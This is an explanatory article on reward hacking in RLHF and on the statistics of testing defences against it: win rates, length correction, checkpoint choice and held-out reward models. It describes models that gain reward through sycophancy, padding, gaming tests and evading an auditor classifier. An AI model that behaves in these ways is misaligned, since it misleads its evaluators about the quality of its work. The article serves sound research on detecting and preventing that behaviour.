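# Measuring whether defences against reward hacking improve alignment with human preferences

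## Reward hacking, its defences and the claim to be tested

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score without improving the quality that the score stands for, or while damaging it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system gets a number, called a reward, for each output and learns to favour outputs that get higher rewards. Because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, developers of language models train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

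The predicted preference is only a proxy for what people actually prefer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case that OpenAI explained in April 2026. The company had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and that model happened to score outputs that mentioned goblins and gremlins above similar outputs that didn't. Training with this reward model produced models that kept bringing up goblins, which nobody had wanted. OpenAI then fine-tuned newer models on those outputs, and the behaviour spread to them.

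Developers have proposed many defences against reward hacking. The usual evidence for a defence is that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer the answers of the model with the defence. Whether this preference shows better alignment with what people want depends on several assumptions, most of which concern how the reward was produced.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reward model* $r_\phi(x, y)$ takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is trained on human choices between answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers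 per prompt. Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairs of answers.

To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a paper of 1952. It ties the probability that a person picks answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ to the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

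A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of one means that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of three means 95%. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The loss also reflects which answer won, but not why. If one contractor picks an answer because it is correct and another picks it because it looks thorough, both choices affect the parameters in the same way. The choices are also noisy, and contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

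With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

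### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Answer length is a common example of reward hacking. Human raters often find complicated answers hard to check, and long ones look thorough, so raters favour longer answers more than their quality justifies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward model learns this preference and training then fills answers with repetition, heavy formatting and empty phrases.

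Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a reward model doing this with school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older reward model built on the DeBERTa language model did no better than chance at choosing between the wrong answer and the short correct one. It usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. The mathematics was the same in both correct versions, so the difference came from the extra words.

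A little algebra shows how training magnifies such a flaw. If the policy is flexible enough, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a reward model scores a padded answer 0.5 higher than a concise one that readers slightly prefer. If the starting policy writes one padded answer for every hundred concise ones, training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies those odds by $e^{5}$, about 148, and padding becomes the more common style. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only 2.7 and padding stays rare. But the stronger penalty also limits an answer that scored 0.5 higher because it was right to the same 2.7-fold increase in odds, because the formula has no term for whether a higher score is deserved.

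The reward model stands in for the *true reward*, which here means how good an answer is by people's considered preference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that this is a very strong condition, which a proxy made by leaving terms out of the true reward usually fails to meet. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a reference policy to the definition, so that the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the kind of behaviour its makers had in mind when they built it. This fits the usual course of training,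 in which the true reward first rises with the proxy score and later falls. The correlation holds at the start, but the policy then moves to kinds of answers that the training comparisons hardly covered.

### Kinds of defence

The KL penalty is one defence, and the others act at different points in the same pipeline. Penalties on a known bias lower the score, for instance by an amount that grows with the length of the answer. Some developers instead change the reward model's training data or architecture so that it relies less on style, though *UMM-RM* (2025) cautions that a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases. Ensembles combine several reward models in the hope that if one overrates an answer, the others will not. Reward shaping passes the score through a bounded function with diminishing returns, so pushing one trait to an extreme gains little. Early stopping halts training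 when some indicator suggests that hacking has begun.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows how developers typically argue for such a method. With GPT-4 as the judge, early stopping guided by a hacking detector had a substantially higher win rate than ordinary training with the standard reward model, and it also beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty. Rogero concludes that the field has yet to find a defence that keeps working as models grow more capable.

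### Fewer hacks and better answers

Papers on defences report two quantities that are easily confused. A *hack rate* is the share of answers in which a particular exploit occurs, such as rewriting a test or giving in to a user who is wrong. A *preference gain* is an increase in how often an evaluator picks the defended policy's answer over that of an undefended policy trained in the same way but without the defence. The hack rate covers only the exploits that somebody thought to count, and it doesn't measure what the policy does when it isn't hacking.

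In programming tasks, researchers can check the second part directly, because tests show whether the code works. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made the test environments harder to exploit. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), every defence tried brought hacking below 20%, but only penalising detected hacks and removing hacks from the initial training data preserved performance on the real task. Inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed, lowered true reward early on, and the policy recovered only part of the loss. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports both hack rate and coding ability for every method, but the models can overwrite the evaluator only during the hack-rate test.

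The fullest side-by-side figures come from Adversarial Reward Auditing, a defence proposed in February 2026. One policy, the Hacker, learns to earn high reward while escaping detection. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers using the reward model's internal activations. The method then freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy on the reward $r_\phi \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's confidence, between zero and one, that the answer is genuine. The paper compares this method with five older defences on Llama-2-7B, averaging three runs of each.

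| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Test gaming (%) | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.2 | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| No defence | 72.4 | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ODIN | 51.6 | 63.4 | 195 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 33.5 |
| InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
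| Ensemble | 52.8 | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Filtering | 55.1 | 50.3 | 241 | 22.6 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 38.4 | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

Sycophancy here means dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference text, and Pass@1 is the share of programming problems for which the first attempt passes hidden tests. ODIN and InfoRM are reward models with modified training. ODIN uses two output heads to separate length from quality, and InfoRM removes features irrelevant to the task. Filtering discards outputs with unusually high rewards.

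Undefended training doubled sycophancy and nearly doubled helpfulness. All five older defences lowered sycophancy, but they also reduced helpfulness by between 8.6 and 26.5 points. Filtering is the clearest example, because it lowered sycophancy by 17 points and helpfulness by 26, and anyone who saw only the sycophancy results would call it a success. Judged by the three hack measures alone, the best policy in the table is the starting model, which has had no reinforcement learning.

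Adversarial Reward Auditing avoids the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving helpfulness in this experiment. Its helpfulness score is 0.4 points higher than that of undefended training, a difference better read as no loss than as a gain. The trade-off returned in a separate sweep when the designers doubled the weight on the Hacker's evasion of the Auditor. Sycophancy fell from 36.4% to 34.9%, but helpfulness also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9.

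Hidden tests can determine whether a program works. No such tests exist for a letter of condolence or advice about a lease, so evaluators have to compare whole answers instead of using Pass@1.

### The inference, premise by premise

Suppose a developer trains one policy with a defence and one without, and an evaluator compares their answers on 100 prompts. The evaluator may be a group of people, a second reward model not used in training, or a *judge*, a language model that compares or scores answers. The defended policy wins 58 times. The developer needs six premises to conclude from this that the defence has brought the model closer to human preferences.

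1. The comparison is fair and large enough. The two policies should differ in the defence and in nothing else that sways the evaluator. The numbers matter as well: two equally good policies produce a split at least as lopsided as 58 to 42 about 13 times in 100.

2. The evaluator agrees with people on the outputs of *optimized* policies. Agreement on ordinary answers is easier to measure and may not carry over. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected, for example, were between outputs of policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

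3. The evaluator's errors are not the reward model's errors. If both overrate long answers, a defence that cures padding will lose the comparison for having worked. Human evaluators don't automatically escape this, since the reward model may have picked up its taste for length from people in the first place.

4. The evaluator answers a question about the whole answer. GPT-4 could partly separate exploits from genuine answers in the Adversarial Reward Auditing experiments, even where the reward model scored both kinds about equally, but its prompt told it to look for exploits. A verdict on one trait, or on a fixed list of criteria, leaves out whatever the question left out.

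5. The gain does not hide a new bias. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, whose makers had curated the data against length bias, now mark down long correct answers.

6. People's votes reflect what they want on reflection. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors did not write most of the prompts and could misread what the user was after. The instructions also changed along the way. While producing training data the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers "really care about". The same people could therefore have voted differently on the same pair of answers, depending on which stage of the project it came up in.

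## The win rate and what makes a comparison fair

Evaluators often cannot choose between two answers, so a win rate needs a rule for ties, and the usual rule counts a tie as half a win. If the defended policy wins on a share $w$ of $n$ prompts and ties on a share $t$, its win rate is

$$W = w + \tfrac{1}{2}t.$$

Under this rule, a policy compared with itself scores 0.5, and the two sides' scores always add up to one. The share of wins alone doesn't show which policy is better, because a policy that wins 45% of comparisons is ahead if it loses 30% and behind if it loses 55%.

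The score also depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. Each prompt contributes 1, ½ or 0, and the spread of these values gives the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(W) = \sqrt{\frac{w + t/4 - W^2}{n}}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate. In the earlier example of 58 wins and 42 losses, the standard error is 0.049, so the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.68. With 800 prompts and the same win rate, the interval would extend about 3.4 percentage points on either side.

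This formula treats both policies as fixed. Training again with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different policy, and adding more prompts doesn't account for that variation. A developer needs several training runs with the defence and several without it to draw conclusions about the defence itself rather than two particular sets of weights.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning answer was. A policy that slightly improves 60 answers out of 100 and ruins the other 40 scores 0.60. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both the average change in a judge's score and the share of answers that got worse, for models that answer questions about images. The largest model, trained with a reward that matched keywords against a reference answer, gained an average of 0.22 points on a scale from 0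 to 10, but 26.4% of its answers were worse than the starting model's.

The order in which the evaluator sees the answers also matters, because judges may favour a position. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 30% of pairs, regardless of content, and prefers the defended policy on 60% of the rest. The defended policy's win rate is then 0.72 if its answer always comes first and 0.42 if it always comes second. Judging every pair in both orders gives 0.57, because each policy wins once on the pairs where the judge ignores content, and these count as ties. This removes the advantage of position, but the ties bring the win rate closer to 0.5 than the true 0.60, so a balanced comparison with such a judge tends to understate real differences.

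*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* had each pair of answers judged in both orders. Other evaluations pick one order at random for each prompt, which gives the same result on average but with more noise. Judging in both orders does not double $n$, since the two verdicts are about the same pair of answers.

### The choice of opponent

Comparing the defended policy with the starting model measures the whole effect of reinforcement learning, including what the ordinary reward would have achieved without the defence. To isolate the defence's effect, researchers must compare the defended policy with the undefended one. Many papers use a third model instead, often a well-known commercial one, because it lets laboratories put their results on a common scale without sharing weights.

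When two policies are each compared with a third model, the one with the higher win rate may still lose to the other head to head. For example, suppose an evaluator ranks the answers of a defended policy, an undefended policy and a third model on ten prompts.

| Number of prompts | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Undefended | Defended | Third model |
| 4 | Third model | Undefended | Defended |
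| 3 | Defended | Third model | Undefended |

The defended policy beats the third model on six of ten prompts, and the undefended policy beats it on three. But the undefended policy beats the defended one on seven of the ten, even though the evaluator is consistent on every prompt. If each policy had a single strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 0.6 and 0.3 against the third model would imply that the defended policy beats the undefended one 78% of the time. The prediction fails because the policies do well on different prompts.

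*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B with several variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, plain GRPO beat the starting model 72.7% of the time, and a version with settings tuned to control length beat it 66.1% of the time. (Both figures include a correction for length, explained below.) The order reversed against GPT-4 Turbo, with 15.1% for plain GRPO and 16.8% for the tuned version. The reversal may be noise, since 1.7 points is about one standard error for a difference between two such rates on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Even then, there is a problem, because both policies lost to GPT-4 Turbo on most prompts and the comparison could barely distinguish them.

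The meaning of "undefended" also depends on whether the comparison policy keeps the KL penalty, which is part of the standard recipe. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares its reward model, InfoRM, against policies trained on a standard reward model, both with and without the penalty. The table converts the paper's GPT-4 verdicts into win rates, counting each tie as half a win. The prompts test either harmlessness or helpfulness.

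| Base model | Harmless, opponent without KL penalty (%) | Harmless, opponent with KL penalty (%) | Helpful, opponent without KL penalty (%) | Helpful, opponent with KL penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 78 | 53 | 72 | 77 |
| Llama3-8B | 81 | 49 | 60 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 80 | 52 | 83 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 46 | 79 | 74 |

On harmlessness, InfoRM wins easily against the opponent trained without a KL penalty but roughly draws with the penalized one, and on Qwen2.5-7B it loses to the penalized one. On helpfulness, the penalized opponent is much weaker, and for both Llama models InfoRM beats it by more than it beats the unpenalized one. A paper that reported only the harmlessness results against the unpenalized opponent would describe the test accurately but mislead readers about how well the defence works.

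The same paper also proposes a distribution-level regularizer called IBL. InfoRM represents each answer as a point in a compressed internal space. IBL measures how far a new answer lies from the starting model's answers in that space, allowing for the shape of their distribution, and subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward. IBL's contribution is best measured against InfoRM with a KL penalty, because the two policies then share a reward model and differ in the regularizer. In that comparison, the IBL policies have win rates of 52% to 53% on harmlessness and 67% to 73% on helpfulness. As judged by GPT-4, most of IBL's benefit over an ordinary KL penalty is therefore on helpfulness prompts.

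### A human check with 50 pairs

Human comparisons cost much more than judge verdicts, so papers on defences tend to have few of them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) included human comparisons to test whether its defence improved alignment with people or only agreement with another reward model.

Duan and colleagues' method, BNRM, builds each reward from many small, non-negative factors. Only a few factors are active for any one answer, and training drives the global weight of many factors towards zero, which is meant to discard cues such as length. They used a BNRM reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two experts with PhD backgrounds then compared 50 randomly chosen pairs of answers to difficult prompts from Arena-Hard, without knowing which model had written which answer.

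The headline result is 51% wins and 18% ties, a win rate of 0.60 if ties count as half a win. With 50 independent verdicts, the 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.72, which includes a draw (0.50). With 100, it would run from about 0.51 to 0.69, which excludes a draw. So whether the result can be distinguished from a draw depends on how the paper pooled its experts' verdicts.

It averaged the two experts' results. One expert gave 52% wins, 6% ties and 42% losses, for a win rate of 0.55. The other gave 50% wins, 30% ties and 20% losses, for a win rate of 0.65. The experts plainly had different ideas of what counts as a tie, since one called three and the other fifteen. If they saw the same 50 pairs, as the description suggests, they must have disagreed on at least twelve of them.

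Two verdicts on one pair give less information than verdicts on two pairs, because both experts react to the same answers. If their scores have correlation $\rho$, the pooled result carries about as much information as $100/(1+\rho)$ independent verdicts. Ruling out a draw takes about 75 independent verdicts, so the correlation must be below roughly one third. The InstructGPT contractors' rate of agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45 if they favoured neither side overall. At that correlation, the lower end of the interval falls just under 0.50, so the human check favours the trained model but doesn't rule out a draw.

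GPT-4.1 compared the same two models on Arena-Hard and gave the trained one 49.9% wins and 27.7% ties, a win rate of 0.64. This is close to the experts' 0.60, and Duan and colleagues present the two results as confirming each other. But there were so few human verdicts that the experts' result is compatible with anything from a tiny preference for the trained model to one much larger than GPT-4.1's.

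The choice of opponent limits the conclusion more than the sample size does. Both evaluators compared the BNRM policy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model might also have scored 0.60 or more against that opponent. Duan and colleagues did train policies with other reward models, but they compared them with BNRM only on benchmarks that have fixed answers, such as school mathematics and trivia. They conclude that reducing reward hacking "translates into genuine improvements in response quality". The experts' votes support the improvement but don't show whether the reduction in hacking caused it. A comparison with the undefended policy would have been more informative, even with fifty pairs instead of a hundred.

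### Why one checkpoint is not enough

Quality tends to rise and then fall under reward hacking, so the gap between a defended and an undefended policy depends on when they are compared. Two policies can be equally good at step 40 and far apart at step 60, so a paper that reports only one checkpoint doesn't show readers how the gap changes during training.

The curves come from Wang and Xiong, whose method, AutoRule, uses a reasoning model to explain why people or judges preferred one answer to another, then distils those explanations into a list of rules. During training, a smaller language model checks each new answer against the rules, and the share of rules the answer satisfies counts towards its reward, alongside the score from the usual reward model. Wang and Xiong compared AutoRule with three GRPO baselines: the plain version, the length-tuned version and one with an explicit length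 penalty. They trained all four for two passes over the data and saved a checkpoint every two steps.

At first, the four policies had similar win rates against the starting model. After step 52, the win rates of plain GRPO and the version with a length penalty declined, while those of AutoRule and the length-tuned version held steady. On AlpacaEval prompts, which come from outside the training data, AutoRule finished about five points ahead of every baseline.

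Each point on these curves is measured on only 128 prompts. The sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way for win rates near 50%, and about 7 for win rates near 20%, where the AlpacaEval results lie. A lead of five percentage points at a single checkpoint could therefore be noise. A lead that persists over many checkpoints is better evidence, but it is weaker than the same number of independent measurements would provide, because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights. If the same 128 prompts are used for all of them, an unlucky draw of prompts also shifts the whole curve.

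*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* plots GPT-4's comparisons of each checkpoint with the starting model, for four base models and three sets of prompts. Policies trained on the standard reward model got markedly worse late in training. A KL penalty prevented most of this decline but also limited the gains. Policies trained with InfoRM stayed stable on the two sets of helpfulness prompts but declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts, and adding IBL largely prevented that decline. A single late checkpoint would have shown IBL's advantage on harmlessness, but not that the advantage came from preventing a decline.

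There are several ways to line up two such curves, and none of them is neutral.

Comparing policies at *equal steps* holds the amount of training fixed. This is easy to do and suits someone with a fixed budget, but policies can move away from the starting policy at very different rates. In Wang and Xiong's experiment, the length-tuned baseline had a KL coefficient five times as large as plain GRPO's and a lower learning rate. It may have held steady after step 52 because it controlled length, or because it had not yet moved as far from the starting policy.

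The optimal policy given earlier depends on the reward only through the ratio $r_\phi/\beta$, so a defence that halves every reward leads to the same policy as doubling the KL penalty. If runs are compared after the same number of training steps, such a defence could appear to reduce hacking when it only slows training.

Comparing at *equal KL* catches this trick. One plots quality against distance from the starting model, and a method that merely moves more slowly traces the same curve as before. Duan and colleagues ran one test of this kind with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a fixed model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The usual formula for the divergence is

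$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which depends only on $n$. Any two reward models that choose among the same number of answers are therefore compared at equal KL automatically. Duan and colleagues went up to $n = 405$, a divergence of about 5. On the newer of their two Gemma models, the ordinary reward model awarded its own selections the highest scores of the three methods tested, and a separate reward model standing in for people gave those same selections the lowest.

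Comparing policies at equal KL also introduces distortions. The divergence of an answer is summed over its tokens, so a policy that writes longer answers has a higher KL even if its divergence per token is the same. Some harmless changes, such as a consistent new layout, also add a lot of KL. The argument for IBL is that it lets a policy move further from the starting model without hacking, so stopping it at the KL of the method it is compared with would remove that claimed advantage.

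The third option is to compare each policy at its *best checkpoint*, which is closest to what a sensible developer would release. Suppose the undefended policy peaks at a win rate of 0.70 against the starting model and then falls to 0.50, while the defended policy reaches 0.70 and stays there. The defence then appears to be a large improvement at the end of training but no improvement at the best checkpoints. It has made the choice of when to stop training matter less, which is useful when nobody can tell where the peak is, but it has not produced better answers than early stopping would have. In one of Yao and colleagues' runs, judged quality fell steadily while the reward rose, so the best checkpoint was the starting model. Leaving it out of the comparison would have made any defence look better.

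If the same evaluator verdicts are used both to pick the best checkpoint and to report its win rate, the reported figure is usually too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. With 20 checkpoints of equal quality, a true win rate of 0.50 and independent errors on 128 prompts each, the best one would score about 0.58 on average. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

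The bias generally doesn't cancel, even though both policies benefit from it. A defended policy with a long plateau has many checkpoints near its maximum, and so many chances at a lucky score, while an undefended policy with a sharp peak has only a few. With 20 candidates for the defended policy and five for the undefended one, the same assumptions give the defended policy a lead of about three points from the bias alone.

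Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting results on another keeps lucky scores from inflating the results, but the evaluator's biases can still do so. A judge that favours long answers will pick the checkpoint that pads most, then favour it again on fresh prompts. It is therefore better to choose checkpoints with a different evaluator or with a signal that involves no preference verdict. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* offers one such signal, an early-stopping detector that measures the share of answers that are statistical outliers from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's internal space. Because the detector relies on the defence's own reward model, it may be a better guide for that defence than for others.

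### Correcting for length

Defences often change how long answers are, and evaluators often prefer length for its own sake. The best-known correction for this is in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, the judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. The paper showed that this win rate was easy to exploit. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

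Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\lambda_m \tanh\big(\Delta_x / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The value $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms allow models to respond differently to hard instructions. Once they have fitted the coefficients, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and average what remains:

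$$W^{\mathrm{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Setting the length term to zero predicts what the judge would have decided if the two answers in every pair had been equally long. If two models are equal in quality, the first and last terms vanish. If one of them always writes answers one standard deviation longer, then with $\lambda_m = 1$ it wins 68% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it. The corrected rate is an untested estimate, because nobody rewrites the answers to equal length and has the judge compare them again.

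The regression estimates the effect of length from differences between prompts. The length coefficient grows if a model wins more often where its answers are unusually long compared with the baseline's. If a model padded every answer by about the same amount, the data could not separate the effect of padding from the model's quality, and Dubois and colleagues deliberately penalize large length coefficients, so much of the gain from padding would probably remain in the model's score. They added the penalty to block a different exploit, in which a developer shortens answers wherever the model does badly so that the regression attributes the losses to brevity.

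They tested the correction by repeating the request for concise or detailed answers with several models. The table shows how many points higher each model's win rate against ordinary GPT-4 Turbo answers was when the model was asked for detail rather than brevity.

| Model | Gain from detail, uncorrected (points) | Gain from detail, length-controlled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.4 | 9.7 |
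| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.2 | 12.1 |

The effect of the instruction almost vanishes for Mixtral and shrinks by three quarters for GPT-4 Turbo, but it shrinks much less for the last two models. Dubois and colleagues prefer a relative measure of spread, which fell from 25% to 10% overall.

They also compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's voters may also like long answers, so agreement with them is only partial evidence that the correction works as intended.

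The main objection to controlling for length is that longer answers are sometimes better because of what they include. A recipe that gives the oven temperature, for example, is longer and more useful than one that leaves it out. If a model writes longer answers on the prompts where it has more to contribute, the regression attributes wins to length that came from content. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length. It also reports that a single model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. It proposes stating a length limit in the instruction, so that an answer over the limit fails to do what the user asked. This makes the test clearer, but keeping to a stated limit is a different skill from judging how much a user needs to read.

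The length correction can decide the outcome of a comparison between defences. AutoRule's main result is a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline, a relative improvement of 28.6%. But this version of AutoRule also instructed the checking model to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was concise. When Wang and Xiong removed both this instruction and a rescaling of the rule reward, the length-controlled win rate fell to 14.5%, slightly below plain GRPO's 15.1%, while the uncorrected rate fell only from 18.6% to 17.8%.

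So without these two additions, the rules showed no advantage on the corrected measure. Because the experiment changed two things at once, it cannot show how much of the loss came from the missing request for brevity. It does show why a paper should report both rates together with average answer lengths. When a defence gains only on the corrected rate, its answers may have lost some padding, or the regression may be raising the score of answers that are shorter because they omit content. No correction for length can detect how a length penalty affects an answer's other traits.

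### Controls in use in 2026

LMSYS (2024), which then published Chatbot Arena's results, extended the idea from length to style. Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression on people's votes, in which each model has a coefficient. Style control adds four variables to that regression: the differences between the two answers in token count, Markdown headers, bold text and lists. Each variable gets its own coefficient, so a model's coefficient estimates its strength after allowing for these features. Style control estimates voters' general taste for length and formatting, whereas the AlpacaEval correction fits a separate length effect for every model.

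In July 2026, Arena, as the site is now called, still described style control with the same four features. It has also published an adjustment for tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced this adjustment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. People vote while using a live service, so a model may lose votes for being slow, regardless of the text of its answers.

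These controls cover only the features someone has thought to list, and research on defences has not adopted any of them as standard. Wang and Xiong give corrected and uncorrected AlpacaEval rates side by side. Duan and colleagues give uncorrected shares of wins, ties and losves for both GPT-4.1 and the human experts. They also show that their method makes the *reward model* less sensitive to length. On a test set where the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But that test uses ready-made answers, so it doesn't measure how long the trained policy's own answers were or whether length helped them win.

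## Held-out preference data and held-out reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model on answers that have already been written. They take comparisons they kept out of its training and count how often its scores agree with people's choices. What the test shows depends on how these comparisons differ from the training data. Researchers can hold out prompts, labels, the models that wrote the answers, or the outputs of the trained policy.

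Testing on new prompts shows whether a policy has memorized its training prompts. Memorization seems to matter little when training is short. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies for six passes over their prompts and found nearly identical rewards on those prompts and on unseen ones.

New *labels* show whether the reward model has fitted noise in one set of votes, and labels from new annotators also show whether it has fitted the habits of particular people. In the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared labels on about 320 pairs. Their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One likely reason is that fitting a model to many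 votes averages out some of the noise in each.

Testing a reward model on answers from new *answer-writing models* shows whether it works only on the kind of writing it was trained on. Bai and colleagues collected nearly all their comparisons between answers from models with 52 billion parameters. When they later trained much smaller policies, some runs became unstable, and they suspect that the small models' writing differed too much from the reward model's training data.

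Only the trained policy's own outputs contain the answers that optimization has found. Suppose one ordinary answer in 10,000 contains an exploit that adds 1 to the reward. The exploit will hardly affect a test on ordinary answers. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution given earlier multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so it appears in roughly two thirds of the trained policy's answers.

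### Two reward models from one dataset

Collecting new human votes on a policy's outputs is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second. This resembles the usual split between training and test data, except that a model replaces the test labels and can score answers no person has seen.

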